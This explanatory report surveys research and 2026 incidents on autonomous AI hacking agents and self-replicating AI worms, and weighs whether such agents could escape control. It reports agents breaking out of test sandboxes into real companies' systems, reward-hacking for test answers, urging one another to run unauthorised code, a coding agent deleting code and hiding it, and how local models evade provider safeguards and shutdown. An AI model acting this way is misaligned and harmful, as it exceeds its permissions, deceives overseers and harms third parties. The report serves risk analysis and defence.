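# Autonomous hacking agents and uncontrolled AI spread

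## What a hacking agent is and what is claimed about it

An autonomous hacking agent is an AI model that plans and carries out computer intrusions without a person directing each step, using software that lets it run commands. Security firms use these agents to find weaknesses in their clients' networks, and criminals and spies have obvious uses for them too. People who study the risks of AI also worry that the agents could spread. Hacking agents run on computers as well as attack them, so an agent that can take over a machine may also be able to set up a copy of itself there, and the copy may do the same to the next machine. Some researchers therefore argue that the first AI to spread beyond anyone's control need not match people at everything. It could be strong at hacking and the computer administration that goes with it, but unremarkable at most other things.

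For years the argument had little support because AI models were poor hackers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that as late as 2025, the best models could find flaws in software but were weak at writing code to exploit them. That changed in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In the same year, two research groups built self-copying agents inside closed test networks, and their experiments give the clearest picture so far of how such agents work.

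### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or contact another computer. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory of what has happened so far and a loop in which to act. The operator, whoever launches the agent, writes a goal, and the harness passes it to the model with a list of the available tools. The model responds with a command. The harness runs the command on a real machine and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next command. The loop may repeat hundreds of times before the agent reaches its goal or gives up.

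Suppose the goal is to gain access to a server. The model's first command might check which services the server offers, and the reply might show a website with an outdated login page. The model then tries to exploit a known weakness in pages of that kind. If the server returns an error, the model uses the error to adjust its next attempt.

A harness can be very simple. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave some models a single tool, a command line, and a rule that approved every command automatically. For other models, they used off-the-shelf coding assistants and turned off the step where a person confirms each command. A hacking agent can therefore share nearly all its parts with a coding assistant and differ mainly in its goal and permissions.

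A harness can also provide much of an agent's ability. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, wanted to use a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Such models lose track of long tasks and know less about hacking techniques than large ones do. The researchers split each intrusion into phases, kept a structured memory of discoveries, and gave the model reference material as needed. They concluded that small models already make good enough decisions and mostly lack information, which a harness can supply. If they are right, testing a model without a harness can badly understate what an agent built on it can do.

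### Weights, and who can switch an agent off

A trained model is a file of learned numbers called weights. Running the model, called inference, means loading the weights into a computer's memory and doing a great deal of arithmetic with them for every word the model produces. Large models need several specialised processors at once, while smaller ones need fewer. In experiments by Air and colleagues, a model with 27 billion weights ran on one data-centre graphics processor, and a model with 122 billion needed two.

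Who can stop an agent depends largely on where its model runs. Many of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers. An agent built on one of them sends text to the company and gets the next command back, so the company can refuse the request, limit the traffic or close the account. Closing the account stops every copy of the harness that depends on it. Such an agent also cannot ordinarily copy its own model, because the harness does not contain the weights and someone would first have to steal them.

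Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An agent that carries a copy of them needs neither the developer's permission nor a connection to the developer's servers. Guan and colleagues point out that a commercial service's refusals, content filters and rate limits do not affect a worm that runs a local model, and that whoever controls the machine can also bypass the safeguards trained into the model. Defenders therefore have to find and disable every copy.

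Some cases fall between these two. Air and colleagues also ran the attack with Claude and GPT models, which are available only through their makers' servers. Since these models could not copy themselves, the researchers had them install an open-weight model on the target instead. Cutting off the Claude or GPT account would have stopped the attacker but not the copies it had installed. The worm built by Guan and colleagues installed its model on captured machines that had good graphics processors. On weaker devices, such as cameras, it installed only a light agent that sent its queries to one of the stronger machines. These agents could be stopped by removing the machines they relied on, but the worm had several of those.

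Hacking agents may not always need powerful processors. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report from tests at Anthropic that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as television boxes (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They expect such an agent to spread slowly, with its numbers doubling over days, and to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

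### Worms and botnets

A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another, so the attacker does not have to break into each machine separately. Some worms need unwitting help from a victim who opens an email attachment. Worms go back at least to the Morris worm of 1988. Most carry an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or flaw, in software. They may also carry a payload, which is code that does what the attacker wants, such as encrypting files for ransom. Attackers have often used worms to build botnets, which are sets of hijacked computers that take orders from an attacker or from one another. They then use the botnets to send spam or flood websites with traffic.

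A conventional worm's instructions are fixed when its author releases it. WannaCry, which reached hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, relied on one vulnerability to spread. Months earlier, the software's maker had released a patch, an update that fixes the flaw, and the worm could not use that flaw to infect patched machines. Patching a short list of flaws has been enough to stop worms of this kind.

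An agent that reasons about each target examines the machine, looks for any weakness it can use, and tries something else when an attempt fails, rather than working from a fixed list of exploits. It may get into one machine with a reused password and the next through a flaw in its web server. The worm that Guan and colleagues built read published security notices and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training had ended. Fixing one vulnerability therefore blocks only one way in.

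Adapting to each new target took hundreds of calls to the model, and the worm needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine test network. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the network favoured the attacker, since every machine could reach every other and they had planted known weaknesses throughout, and that even basic barriers between parts of the network would have held the worm back considerably. On the other hand, they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. The experiment is good evidence that a worm can adapt to its targets, but much weaker evidence about how far one would spread on a well-run corporate network.

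The phrase "AI worm" is also used for other things, and conflating them causes much confusion. Halstead and Righetti study the danger that AI will help people write conventional worms, which have fixed instructions and no model inside. Others have shown that a malicious message can copy itself from one AI assistant to another through the text they process, without the models being copied. The argument about hacking agents concerns a stricter sense of self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of its own weights and harness on another machine.

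### The claim in three parts

The idea that AI systems might spread on their own is older than the experiments. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the combined abilities to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles. The argument about hacking agents is distinctive because it proposes that a narrow system might be enough to spread on its own. It contains three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

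The first claim is that a hacking agent could spread. It would have to break into a new machine, move a very large file onto it, get the model running and have the copy repeat the process. This is a claim about capability, which Air and colleagues distinguish from propensity, meaning whether a system would try to replicate at all. Propensity may matter little for a hacking agent, since the operator may simply tell it to replicate, as these researchers did.

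The second claim is that the agent could persist against its operators' wishes. Any competent attacker wants malicious software that survives the defenders' efforts to remove it. Under this stronger claim, even operators who changed their minds, or found the agent in the wrong network, could not call it back. The agent would not need any desire to survive. In one of the experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy passed the original instructions on to the next and launched it, with no human involvement after the start. These instructions stay in force until someone removes the copies or the agent obeys an order to stop, and the operator may have provided no way to send one.

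Spreading and persisting do not always go together. A worm might spread through a network in an afternoon and be gone within a week, while another program might sit unnoticed for years on the few machines where it began. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute designed tests for autonomous replication that list copying a model onto new computers separately from staying there for long periods. Public statements often combine the two. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, the group behind the experiments by Air and colleagues, warned The Guardian of a time when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", a remark that also appears in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), imagined agents that live off other people's infrastructure and copy themselves beyond human control.

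The third claim is that a narrow AI is more likely to escape control through hacking than by any other route. A faulty trading program can lose a fortune in minutes, but its owners know which computer it runs on and can turn that computer off. Hacking is unusual among narrow skills because it directly helps a program get into other computers and stay there. The claim could be true even if spreading and persisting were both unlikely, as long as the other routes for narrow AI were even less likely. It covers only narrow AI, so a more general AI might still escape first.

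### Who would release one

A state would want an agent that could spy on a rival's networks, or prepare to sabotage them, for months without sending messages home that might give it away. A criminal group would want to steal or extort money on a larger scale than its members could manage by hand. A careless developer has no hostile aim and wants only to finish a task or test a product quickly, but gives the agent more access than the job requires.

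Among deployers with hostile aims, criminal groups far outnumber states. Halstead and Righetti, drawing on a small survey, estimate that there are about five top-tier states, ten to fifty lesser cyber powers, and a hundred to a thousand criminal groups and similar organisations. Nobody has a comparable count of careless developers, though anyone who runs an agent with broad permissions could become one. Even a routine programming task might lead to harm. In a test described in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic set three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, and the agents ended up releasing self-replicating malware against one another.

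The second claim also has different implications for each deployer. A state has reasons to want a reliable way to recall its agent, since an attack that strays into the wrong country can start a crisis. Criminals have less to lose from a stray copy, and some might prefer an agent that nobody could switch off. The developer would want the agent stopped at once, but may never have planned for having to stop it.

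People hold three main positions on hacking agents. Some think a hacking agent is the most likely way for a narrow AI to get out of control. Others regard it as ordinary malware with an unusually large file. One of the experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, for example, objected that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and worried more about criminals using AI to speed up what they already do. A third group expects more general systems to get out of control first, because surviving in the world takes much more than breaking into computers. The three groups disagree about whether an agent can copy itself across networks whose owners are watching, whether the copies could find enough computers to run on and outlast attempts to remove them, and how much general ability that would take. They also interpret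 the record of escaped hacking tools differently, and disagree about whether a deliberate release should count as loss of control, a term with several competing definitions.

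## The case that hacking agents are the likeliest narrow route

To spread, an AI system needs computers to run on and a way to keep getting more. People who expect hacking agents to escape before other narrow systems argue that hacking supplies most of this by itself. An agent that breaks into a company's cloud account gains processors, and it may find passwords there that open other systems, which can make the next break-in easier. If it steals cryptocurrency, it can rent more processors from online marketplaces that accept it.

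Criminals already do parts of this by hand, using stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency or to run AI models at the account holder's expense. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) rates stolen cloud accounts among the easiest sources of computing power for an agent, because stealing them draws on skills the agent already has and leaves no payment trail. The report, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is one of the fullest statements of the case.

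### Hacking compared with other narrow skills

Other narrow skills can do great harm without giving the system anywhere new to run. A model that designs viruses could help someone start an epidemic, but the virus would spread while the model stayed on the laboratory's server. A trading program can make money to buy computing power, but it trades through an account that a broker can close, and it would need quite different skills to rent a server and install itself there.

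Persuasion comes closer, because a persuasive enough system might talk people into sending it money or running copies of it. Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot with an online following, received $50,000 from the investor Marc Andreessen. It later became a millionaire on paper, after an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency and gave it a share. Ee and colleagues suspect that donors were responding to the novelty of what was really performance art. Even a chatbot that could raise money reliably would have to persuade someone with a suitable computer to run each new copy, whereas a hacking agent wouldn't need anyone's consent.

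Coding agents are probably the next most likely narrow route, because people already give them access to their machines and cloud accounts. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's code without permission and then tried to cover up the mistake. But it used access it already had, and a coding agent would have to start breaking into systems to go further. Models also tend to gain the two skills together. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" threshold for hacking ability was 5.3-Codex, a programming model. The "narrow" system most likely to escape may therefore be a programming model that someone uses for hacking.

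Past worms give some support to the idea that one skill can be enough. Halstead and Righetti argue that worms that destroy data depend mainly on one thing that is hard to obtain, an exploit that works on widely used software, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and in NotPetya, a Russian worm aimed at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

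But those worms were tiny and carried no AI model that needed special processors. Halstead and Righetti also think that espionage and attacks on infrastructure require a much wider set of skills. Their evidence therefore applies better to a worm that does its damage quickly than to an agent that has to stay in place.

### Why operators would take people out of the loop

Skilled hackers are scarce, and each can follow only a limited number of targets at once. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited by Just Security, found that Russian cyber operations became much cruder within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, as the operators used up what they had prepared. Agents would ease that shortage because one operator could run many copies at once, day and night. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in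 which agents carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations.

Autonomous agents also need less contact with the attacker. In an ordinary intrusion, the hacked machine keeps contacting the attacker for instructions, and defenders look for that traffic because it can reveal the intrusion and who is behind it. If they cut the connection, the operation stalls. An agent that chooses its own next step could continue without it. It could also read files on the hacked machine and send back only the valuable ones, whereas a human team might have to copy everything and risk discovery. Ee and colleagues think these advantages may favour greater autonomy even when people are directing the operation.

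They expect states to use such agents first, because early versions will be expensive and difficult to build. Some states would work through contractors, whom they supervise less closely. Members of APT41, a Chinese group that does work for the state, have also attacked video game companies for their own profit. Criminals would follow as costs fell, attracted by agents that could steal enough money to cover their own running costs. Careless developers have no comparable reason to let agents run without human involvement, but others could steal or misuse the agents that security firms build. Criminals have repeatedly done this with Cobalt Strike, a legitimate tool for testing defences.

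None of these motives requires an operator to give up the off switch. The operator can keep the model on its own servers and install only a small program on the target. Guan and colleagues note that the strongest models need too much computing power for a self-contained worm to carry them, so an operator who wants the best model has to run it on its own servers. Ee and colleagues add that attackers may not want to leave a valuable model where defenders could capture it. They suggest that a model on the attacker's servers could instead write tens of thousands of lines of code in advance to cover the situations an attack might meet.

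Attackers have the most reason to send the model itself when a target has no outside connection, as with some industrial control systems. But many of these targets lack the hardware to run even a small model. Attackers therefore have real reasons to make agents autonomous, but much weaker reasons to release one that nobody can recall.

### What a highly autonomous agent would have to do

Ee and colleagues worry about what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs, which can plan and carry out a whole hacking campaign against a well-defended network, over weeks or months, without human supervision. A HACCA must at least match the third level of a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That level corresponds to about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million, and the level below to a single professional with a few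 weeks and $10,000. Criminals working at the third level carried out the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Ee and colleagues think HACCAs could be feasible by the end of the decade.

By definition, a HACCA must both break into networks and keep itself running. Ee and colleagues divide the second task into five core tactics. An agent needs all five unless human operators handle some of them. Hacking skill helps more with some tactics than with others.

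| Core tactic | What the agent has to do | How far hacking skill would help |
|---|---|---|
| Establish and maintain infrastructure | Set up the computers, networks and software it runs on | It provides access to machines; the rest is computer administration |
| Coordinate, command and control | Keep many copies in touch and stop them interfering with one another | It helps to hide the messages, but not to reach joint decisions |
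| Acquire computing power and money | Buy or steal processors and funds | It makes theft easier; spending large sums may still require money laundering and false identities |
| Evade detection and shutdown | Hide, keep spare copies and move before defenders act | It helps a great deal, since human attackers already do much of this |
| Adapt and improve | Improve its harness or retrain its model | It helps little, since this is mostly AI engineering |

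A system that could do all of this would be less narrow than the phrase "hacking agent" suggests. Laundering large thefts might involve shell companies and forged documents. When Ee and colleagues wrote, agents could operate cloud companies' websites but failed completely at identity checks. An agent that steals all its computing power can avoid some of these problems, but it loses machines whenever their owners notice. The HACCA report therefore strongly supports the idea that a very capable hacking agent could be hard to control, but gives weaker support to the idea that hacking skill alone would be enough.

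### How operators could lose control without any ill will

Ee and colleagues describe three ways for operators to lose control. The first is misalignment, in which the agent pursues something other than what its operator meant. In their example, an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. The second is takeover by an adversary, who might seize the agent's command channel or plant instructions in text that it reads. Hacking agents are especially exposed to this because they work on their targets' machines. The third is multi-agent failure, in which many agents interact and cause something nobody intended, even if each works as designed. The report compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs drove share prices down faster than people could respond.

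No pathway requires an AI that wants to escape or do harm. A person may release an agent for ordinary reasons, and the agent may then go much further than they intended.

Ee and colleagues describe a fictional case set in 2029, in which American intelligence developers test a hacking agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. They give the agent its own weights so that it can practise making backups. The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox and gets into the classified network. The developers believe they have cleaned up the network, but months later an unknown attacker with familiar methods begins breaking into cloud companies around the world.

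Something like the first half of that story has since happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet during a hacking test, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fairly ordinary causes. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, and training had sometimes rewarded that kind of cheating. They also rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most agents had already found the answer they needed, but kept going because they wrongly believed the grading required more.

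The agents also adopted goals from one another. One paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's real systems. Another then posted an order to go ahead within six minutes. A researcher at the institute behind the HACCA report argued in Just Security that the year's incidents are real-world evidence of both misalignment and multi-agent failure. The message board supports that reading, since it let agents with separate tasks pool their discoveries, which OpenAI had never intended.

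Two other incidents in 2026 point the same way. Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents taking "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a test. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, compares these cases with OpenAI's. In all three, the agents seemed to be trying to finish the task, or appear to finish it, rather than pursue any broader goal. The testers had also turned off some safety filters, lacked real-time monitoring, and left some path to the internet.

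A state or criminal group would probably create much the same conditions on purpose. It would want an agent without filters, would have to let it reach outside networks, and might avoid close monitoring because the messages could expose the operation. The incidents are therefore good evidence that hacking agents can exceed their instructions without any ill will, but weaker evidence about narrow systems, because the models involved were general and among the strongest in existence. OpenAI could also stop the test runs and quarantine the main model's weights, which an operator could not do with copies scattered across other people's machines.

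### The argument about military agents

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) applies a similar argument to states. Dubber and Lazar think researchers have overlooked the most concrete way to lose control of an AI system. AI safety researchers tend to write about a future superintelligence without explaining how it would do large-scale damage. Scholars of military ethics concentrate on physical weapons, which need maintenance and run out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon of that kind to an industrial accident.

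Software needs no such supplies. They concede that a model in one data-centre rack is as fragile as any single weapon, but copies spread around the world would be much harder to remove. Several machines could also run a model together and replace any machines that defenders removed. Splitting a model this way makes it slow, and they expect the engineering to take a few years. They see it as far easier than building or controlling a superintelligence, so they expect to face military agents long before a superintelligence exists.

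Dubber and Lazar also explain why states might release such agents. States already threaten electricity, water and fuel supplies to put pressure on rivals, so agents built for them would probably target the same services. Smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut the country off from the internet. Such an agent must work without its operators, so perhaps nobody would be left to call it back. Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into using agents before they have fully tested them.

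They argue that this is feasible by going through the seven stages into which the defence company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack, from gathering information to achieving the attacker's aim. They found AI tools that could handle each of the first six stages with little or no help. The last stage, which they called the weakest link, requires an agent to decide what to do in a messy and unfamiliar network. Agents have become much better at this since they wrote in mid-2025. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected came a few months later, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws without anyone directing them.

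One objection to Dubber and Lazar's argument is that autonomous agents are too easily confused, especially by an enemy trying to deceive them. They reply that computer networks follow well-specified rules, and that even simple worms such as WannaCry and NotPetya spread worldwide. But those worms made no decisions of their own, so their success is poor evidence that an agent's decisions would be reliable.

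Another objection is that defenders would notice such a large file moving. Dubber and Lazar cite several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that defenders failed to catch in time. But the agent also has to run the model when it arrives, and Ee and colleagues point out that defenders can watch for the heavy processor use this requires.

Dubber and Lazar are most convincing on why a ban would probably fail. Cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and inspection is difficult because a state that reveals its exploits makes them useless. They propose measures in three areas instead:

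- **Proliferation:** States should not leak their hacking tools or hand them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing relevant models.
- **Defence:** Governments should fund systems that spot unusual behaviour, along with decoys and corrupted data that could trap or disable an agent.
- **Resilience:** Operators of infrastructure should divide their networks into separate segments, and keep manual controls and paper records that work when the computers do not.

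The resilience measures would also help against ordinary attackers, so they are worth having even if no agent ever escapes. They would limit the damage from a lost agent but would not help its operator regain control. Ee and colleagues suggest building in monitoring and fail-safes, such as a hidden means of access that only the operator can use. In Just Security, they acknowledge that these may not be reliable, since a HACCA is built to defeat safeguards and rival states would have reasons to sabotage it.

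### Likeliest is not the same as likely

The case for ranking hacking above other narrow skills is fairly sound. But if a hacking agent had a one in a hundred chance of escaping permanently, and every other kind of narrow system had one in a thousand, hacking would rank first and escape would still be improbable. The ranking also rests mostly on reasoning about what each skill lets a system do. Dubber and Lazar compare cyber agents with physical weapons and superintelligence, and Ee and colleagues aim to assess hacking agents, not to rank them against systems that persuade, trade or design viruses.

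The weakest step in the argument is going from breaking into a computer to having a lasting place to run. The owner can turn off or wipe the computer after noticing the intrusion. WannaCry could do its damage in hours, but an agent that is meant to last has to replace its machines at least as fast as it loses them. A 2025 study that Live Science describes makes the related point that autonomy, persistence, objectives and access matter far more than a model's technical ability to start another copy of itself.

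Ee and colleagues accept much of this. They think loss of control is unlikely with early HACCAs, which may struggle to pay for themselves and could "burn out" before doing significant damage. To remain a threat, an agent would also have to stick to its own objectives and resist its operators' attempts to regain control. They describe a lasting loss of control as a tail risk, meaning it is improbable but would have very serious consequences. They still want governments to prepare for it, because agents that can sustain themselves may arrive with little warning and could soon become difficult to shut down.

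## The case that this is ordinary malware and can be contained

Many network security professionals see the hacking agent as a new version of a threat they already handle. Programs have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, and defenders have learned to contain them by installing updates, watching for odd behaviour, and dividing networks into segments so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. In their view, an AI worm would face the same defences and would also have to move a large file and find expensive chips to run on.

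The history of worms supports this view. Between 1998 and 2005, lone hackers regularly released worms that infected huge numbers of computers. ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, reached about 50 million machines and by one estimate took two weeks to write. Then the big software companies responded. Microsoft began issuing security updates on a regular schedule in 2003, and a year later it changed a default setting in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Email filters blocked the route that most early worms had used. Halstead and Righetti examined a list of major worms in which the only two since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, both of which relied on leaked American exploits. They distrust the list's damage figures but accept that the decline is real.

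### Known flaws and boring controls

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published an AI worm that had broken into an average of 23 machines on a 33-machine test network in a week. One of the calmest responses came from Mike Wilkes, the security chief at Aikido Security, in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. He assumed that attackers were already working on something similar but saw no need for panic. The worm had relied on known weaknesses, and Wilkes argued that "all the boring controls" still work against those.

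Trevor Horwitz, who holds the same job at TrustNet, said that AI worms were not a new category of risk. He also expected real networks to be harder to cross than a laboratory one, because old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools get in an intruder's way. Both men work for companies that sell security, but Wilkes advised against buying anything marketed as protection from AI malware, so his view is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

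Others were no more surprised by the result but took it more seriously. In *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) called the worm a confirmation rather than a breakthrough. In *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026), David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not work on the study, said the worm should push researchers to develop countermeasures quickly.

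The main reply to Wilkes is that patching addresses only some of the weaknesses an agent can use. U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* notes that no update can fix a weak password or a careless setup. People also install updates late. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users took about 100 days to install them. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of popular software now update within two weeks to three months. Even a few weeks' delay matters, because the Toronto worm could work out an attack from a newly published security notice.

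Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the security company RunSybil, said that most organisations already have more flaws than they can realistically fix, and that the hard part is knowing which ones an attacker would use (Goldman, 2026, *A new AI-powered computer worm*). Wilkes conceded that large companies tend to be weak in the areas the worm exploited.

Patching mostly limits how far an agent spreads, rather than whether it spreads at all, because the agent can look for another way in. Segmentation can stop an agent altogether, because a copy that cannot reach new machines cannot spread, however many methods it has. But companies segment their networks unevenly. Halstead and Righetti cite a scenario from Lloyd's, the insurance market, in which a severe worm infects 10 to 20% of the computers at affected companies in most industries. In 2017, NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian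 bank, and WannaCry infected the same share at the telecoms company Telefónica.

### Slow and easy to notice

Jamieson O'Reilly founded Dvuln, which tests clients' defences by attacking them. He told Goldman that an AI worm running its own model has to move very large files between computers, which creates unusual traffic that defenders could spot. Such a worm is also much slower than WannaCry, which spread around the world within a day.

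Security tools have also improved since 2017. Older ones mostly looked for known malicious code, but newer ones also look for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine scanning all the others. Halstead and Righetti think this might limit even a worm that uses previously unknown flaws. Microsoft reported no known WannaCry victims among users of Windows 10, its newest system at the time.

An agent spreads only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new working copy before defenders remove it. If the average is below one, the number of copies shrinks. An agent that takes days to copy itself is easier to contain because defenders have more time to find each copy before it reproduces.

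Such malware could be harder to find than the Toronto experiment suggests, since a criminal would have good reason to add the hiding methods that Guan and colleagues left out. O'Reilly also expects defenders to lose some of their advantage as models get smaller and easier to move.

Many devices have nobody watching them. Zhou and Freeman based their warning about household gadgets on Kimwolf, a botnet that took over more than two million devices, mostly off-brand television boxes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026). They called their estimate rough because it drew on one kind of gadget and one past botnet. Still, slowness is much less of a drawback for an attacker on a television box than on a bank's network, where staff look for intruders.

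### Can agents finish a long attack?

Sceptics could also point to agents' failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reviewed the scientific evidence and concluded that AI systems helped with many steps of a cyberattack but could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. TechInformed quotes its statement that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported." Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and could not recover from simple errors without human help.

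The review found similar limits on escape. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. They had shown they could persist only in certain laboratory settings. But the review also noted that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find flaws and write exploits.

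Part of this assessment is out of date because of results since February. The Toronto worm ran for a week without human help, although it used a small model prone to the mistakes the review describes. Its harness made up for much of that weakness.

The worm was still unreliable. Import AI puts its success rate at about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for then copying itself, or about 37% for the whole sequence. But a worm can spread even if it often fails, because other copies can try the same machine again. An attacker who needs to get into one particular bank unnoticed cannot rely on repeated attempts, so the review's doubts about reliability matter more for an AI spy than for an AI worm.

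The July break-in at Hugging Face weakens the sceptics' argument that agents succeed only in laboratories, since it involved a real company's systems and no person directed it. But those agents ran on models that OpenAI controlled, and the Toronto worm, which carried its own model, attacked systems with planted weaknesses. Neither case shows an agent carrying its own model getting through good defences, which is what the sceptics doubt most.

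Horwitz expected attackers to use AI for separate parts of their work in the near term, such as choosing exploits or writing deceptive emails. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) broadly agrees. Based on cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, it concludes that the greater danger is attackers working faster and more widely across all the usual steps, with fewer resources. But Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, so a worm running an open-weight model would not show up in its records.

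### Why most attackers would want to keep control

Criminals and spies also have reasons not to release a program they cannot steer. The Conficker worm of 2008 infected about ten million computers and attracted so much attention that the Ukrainian gang behind it found the botnet "too hot to use". Russia rarely prosecutes its own cybercriminals, but it arrested the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack after the attack caused a diplomatic incident with the United States.

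States have also had poor results with worms. NotPetya damaged companies in Russia as well as Ukraine, and Halstead and Righetti know of no worm that Russia has released since. North Korea launched WannaCry, apparently to raise money, but mistakes in the code meant that it brought in only about $250,000. North Korean hackers have since stolen up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in a targeted attack. A worm also risks exposing valuable exploits that a state could have used quietly for spying.

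This objection, unlike the technical ones, is about whether anyone would release an agent in the first place. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, concedes a related point in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), stressing that a human has to launch the worm.

But attackers differ greatly in how much they care about the consequences. For each type of attacker, Halstead and Righetti estimated the chance that, in a given year, at least one would be willing to launch a worm that destroys data, if able to. They put the same question to a few cybersecurity experts and to superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The table gives the median answers.

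| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist working alone | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered, and they disagreed widely about organised groups and states. The estimates for people working alone are similar in all three columns, partly because there are so many of them. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests there may be a million hobbyists, so at least one is almost certain to be reckless enough.

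For the past twenty years, the people most willing to release a destructive worm have mostly lacked the skill to build one that works against modern defences. This has protected everyone else, but AI could take that protection away. Although O'Reilly has doubts about the Toronto experiment, he told Goldman that AI is steadily reducing the expertise needed to build such tools.

Deterrence works only on people who are deciding whether to attack, so careless developers are a separate problem. For example, nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face.

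### The same models on both sides

Defenders can use AI too. Lie told Mogensen that the ability to find weaknesses and the ability to fix them are "mirrors of each other". In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that secure software. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and repair weaknesses. In Import AI, Jack Clark imagines defensive agents moving around the internet like white blood cells, although an agent that entered other people's computers to repair them would create other problems.

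Halstead and Righetti think the balance between attack and defence will change over time. AI helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches, but it helps much less with getting those patches installed. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect a new model with better hacking skills to raise the risk of worms for two weeks to three months, while users install patches. After that, defenders may benefit, because they can use AI to test software before releasing it, and attackers have no equivalent opportunity. Halstead and Righetti think this benefit could begin to appear within six to twelve months, as new software replaces old, but they consider the long-term effect unclear.

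Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did when it first released Mythos only to companies with critical software. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, praised the millions of dollars those companies spent finding and fixing bugs. But he told Goldman he considered the Toronto worm "bigger than Mythos" because it showed that a freely available model was good enough. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median respondent expected a four-month head start to reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough.

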